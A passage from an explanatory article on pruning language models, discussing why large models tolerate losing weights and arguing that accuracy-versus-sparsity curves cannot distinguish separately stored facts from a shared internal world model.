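There is some evidence for each. Jaiswal and colleagues found growing numbers of zero weights while training BERT, and these contribute nothing. The four critical neurons of Llama 3.2 1B behave like duplicates, since the model works almost normally with any one of them. The early loss of rare facts suggests that some weights matter for only a few texts.

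Duplicate storage of facts is probably not the main reason large models survive the removal of half their weights. If a large model mostly held extra copies of its facts, a smaller one trained on the same text could store those facts nearly as well. Yet the smaller OPT models recalled fewer of them. The smaller models may also have learned less from each text, so this comparison is only suggestive.

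Another clue is that retraining the ETAPS models restored their text prediction much better than their knowledge and reasoning. General language patterns occur in any sample of text, so the remaining weights can relearn them quickly. A rare fact lost from the weights can return only if the retraining text contains it, and a short retraining run will include few of the facts in the original corpus.

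### What the shape of the decline cannot show

The shape of the pruning curve does not show whether a language model is a collection of independent rules or has one shared model of the world. Either can produce a gradual decline or a sudden failure, although one might expect a collection to shrink gradually as rules disappear and a shared model to fail as a whole.

A network that answers 1,000 questions about the positions of cities could store its knowledge in two ways. If each answer is a separate rule with its own weight, deleting 30% of the weights at random leaves about 700 correct answers. If every answer comes from a single internal map, each deletion blurs the map slightly, and the network fails on questions about neighbouring cities long before it fails on questions about distant ones. Accuracy also declines gradually in this second case, and the network can also be left with 700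 correct answers.

The same holds for a curve of any shape. Let $s_i$ be the sparsity at which question $i$ starts to fail. Accuracy at sparsity $s$ is the share of the $N$ questions that have not yet failed:

$$a(s) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : s_i > s\,\}.$$

The curve shows how many questions fail at each point, but not why they fail or whether they fail for a common reason. Any falling curve can therefore fit both separate rules and a blurred map, with a different choice of thresholds for each.

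A sudden collapse is no more informative about how knowledge is organised. A thousand separate rules will all fail together if each depends on the same constant from an early layer. Llama-7B's dependence on its super weight is therefore compatible with either kind of organisation.

The pattern of errors across repeated prunings would be more informative than average accuracy. Suppose an experimenter prunes a model at random many times, and the model still answers each of two related questions correctly in 70% of the runs. Average accuracy is 70% however the knowledge is stored. But if the questions depend on separate rules, the model will answer both correctly in about 49% of the runs, whereas if they depend on the same part of a map, it could answer both correctly in up to 70%.

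Such a test would need unrelated questions for comparison, because losing a shared constant makes all answers fail together. It would also help to check whether the wrong answers are consistent with each other. If the model stores a map and the damage moves Paris too far east on it, the wrong distances to Madrid and Berlin should fit the same false position, whereas errors from separate rules need not. Even then, two separate rules about Paris might fail together because both start from the same representation of the word.
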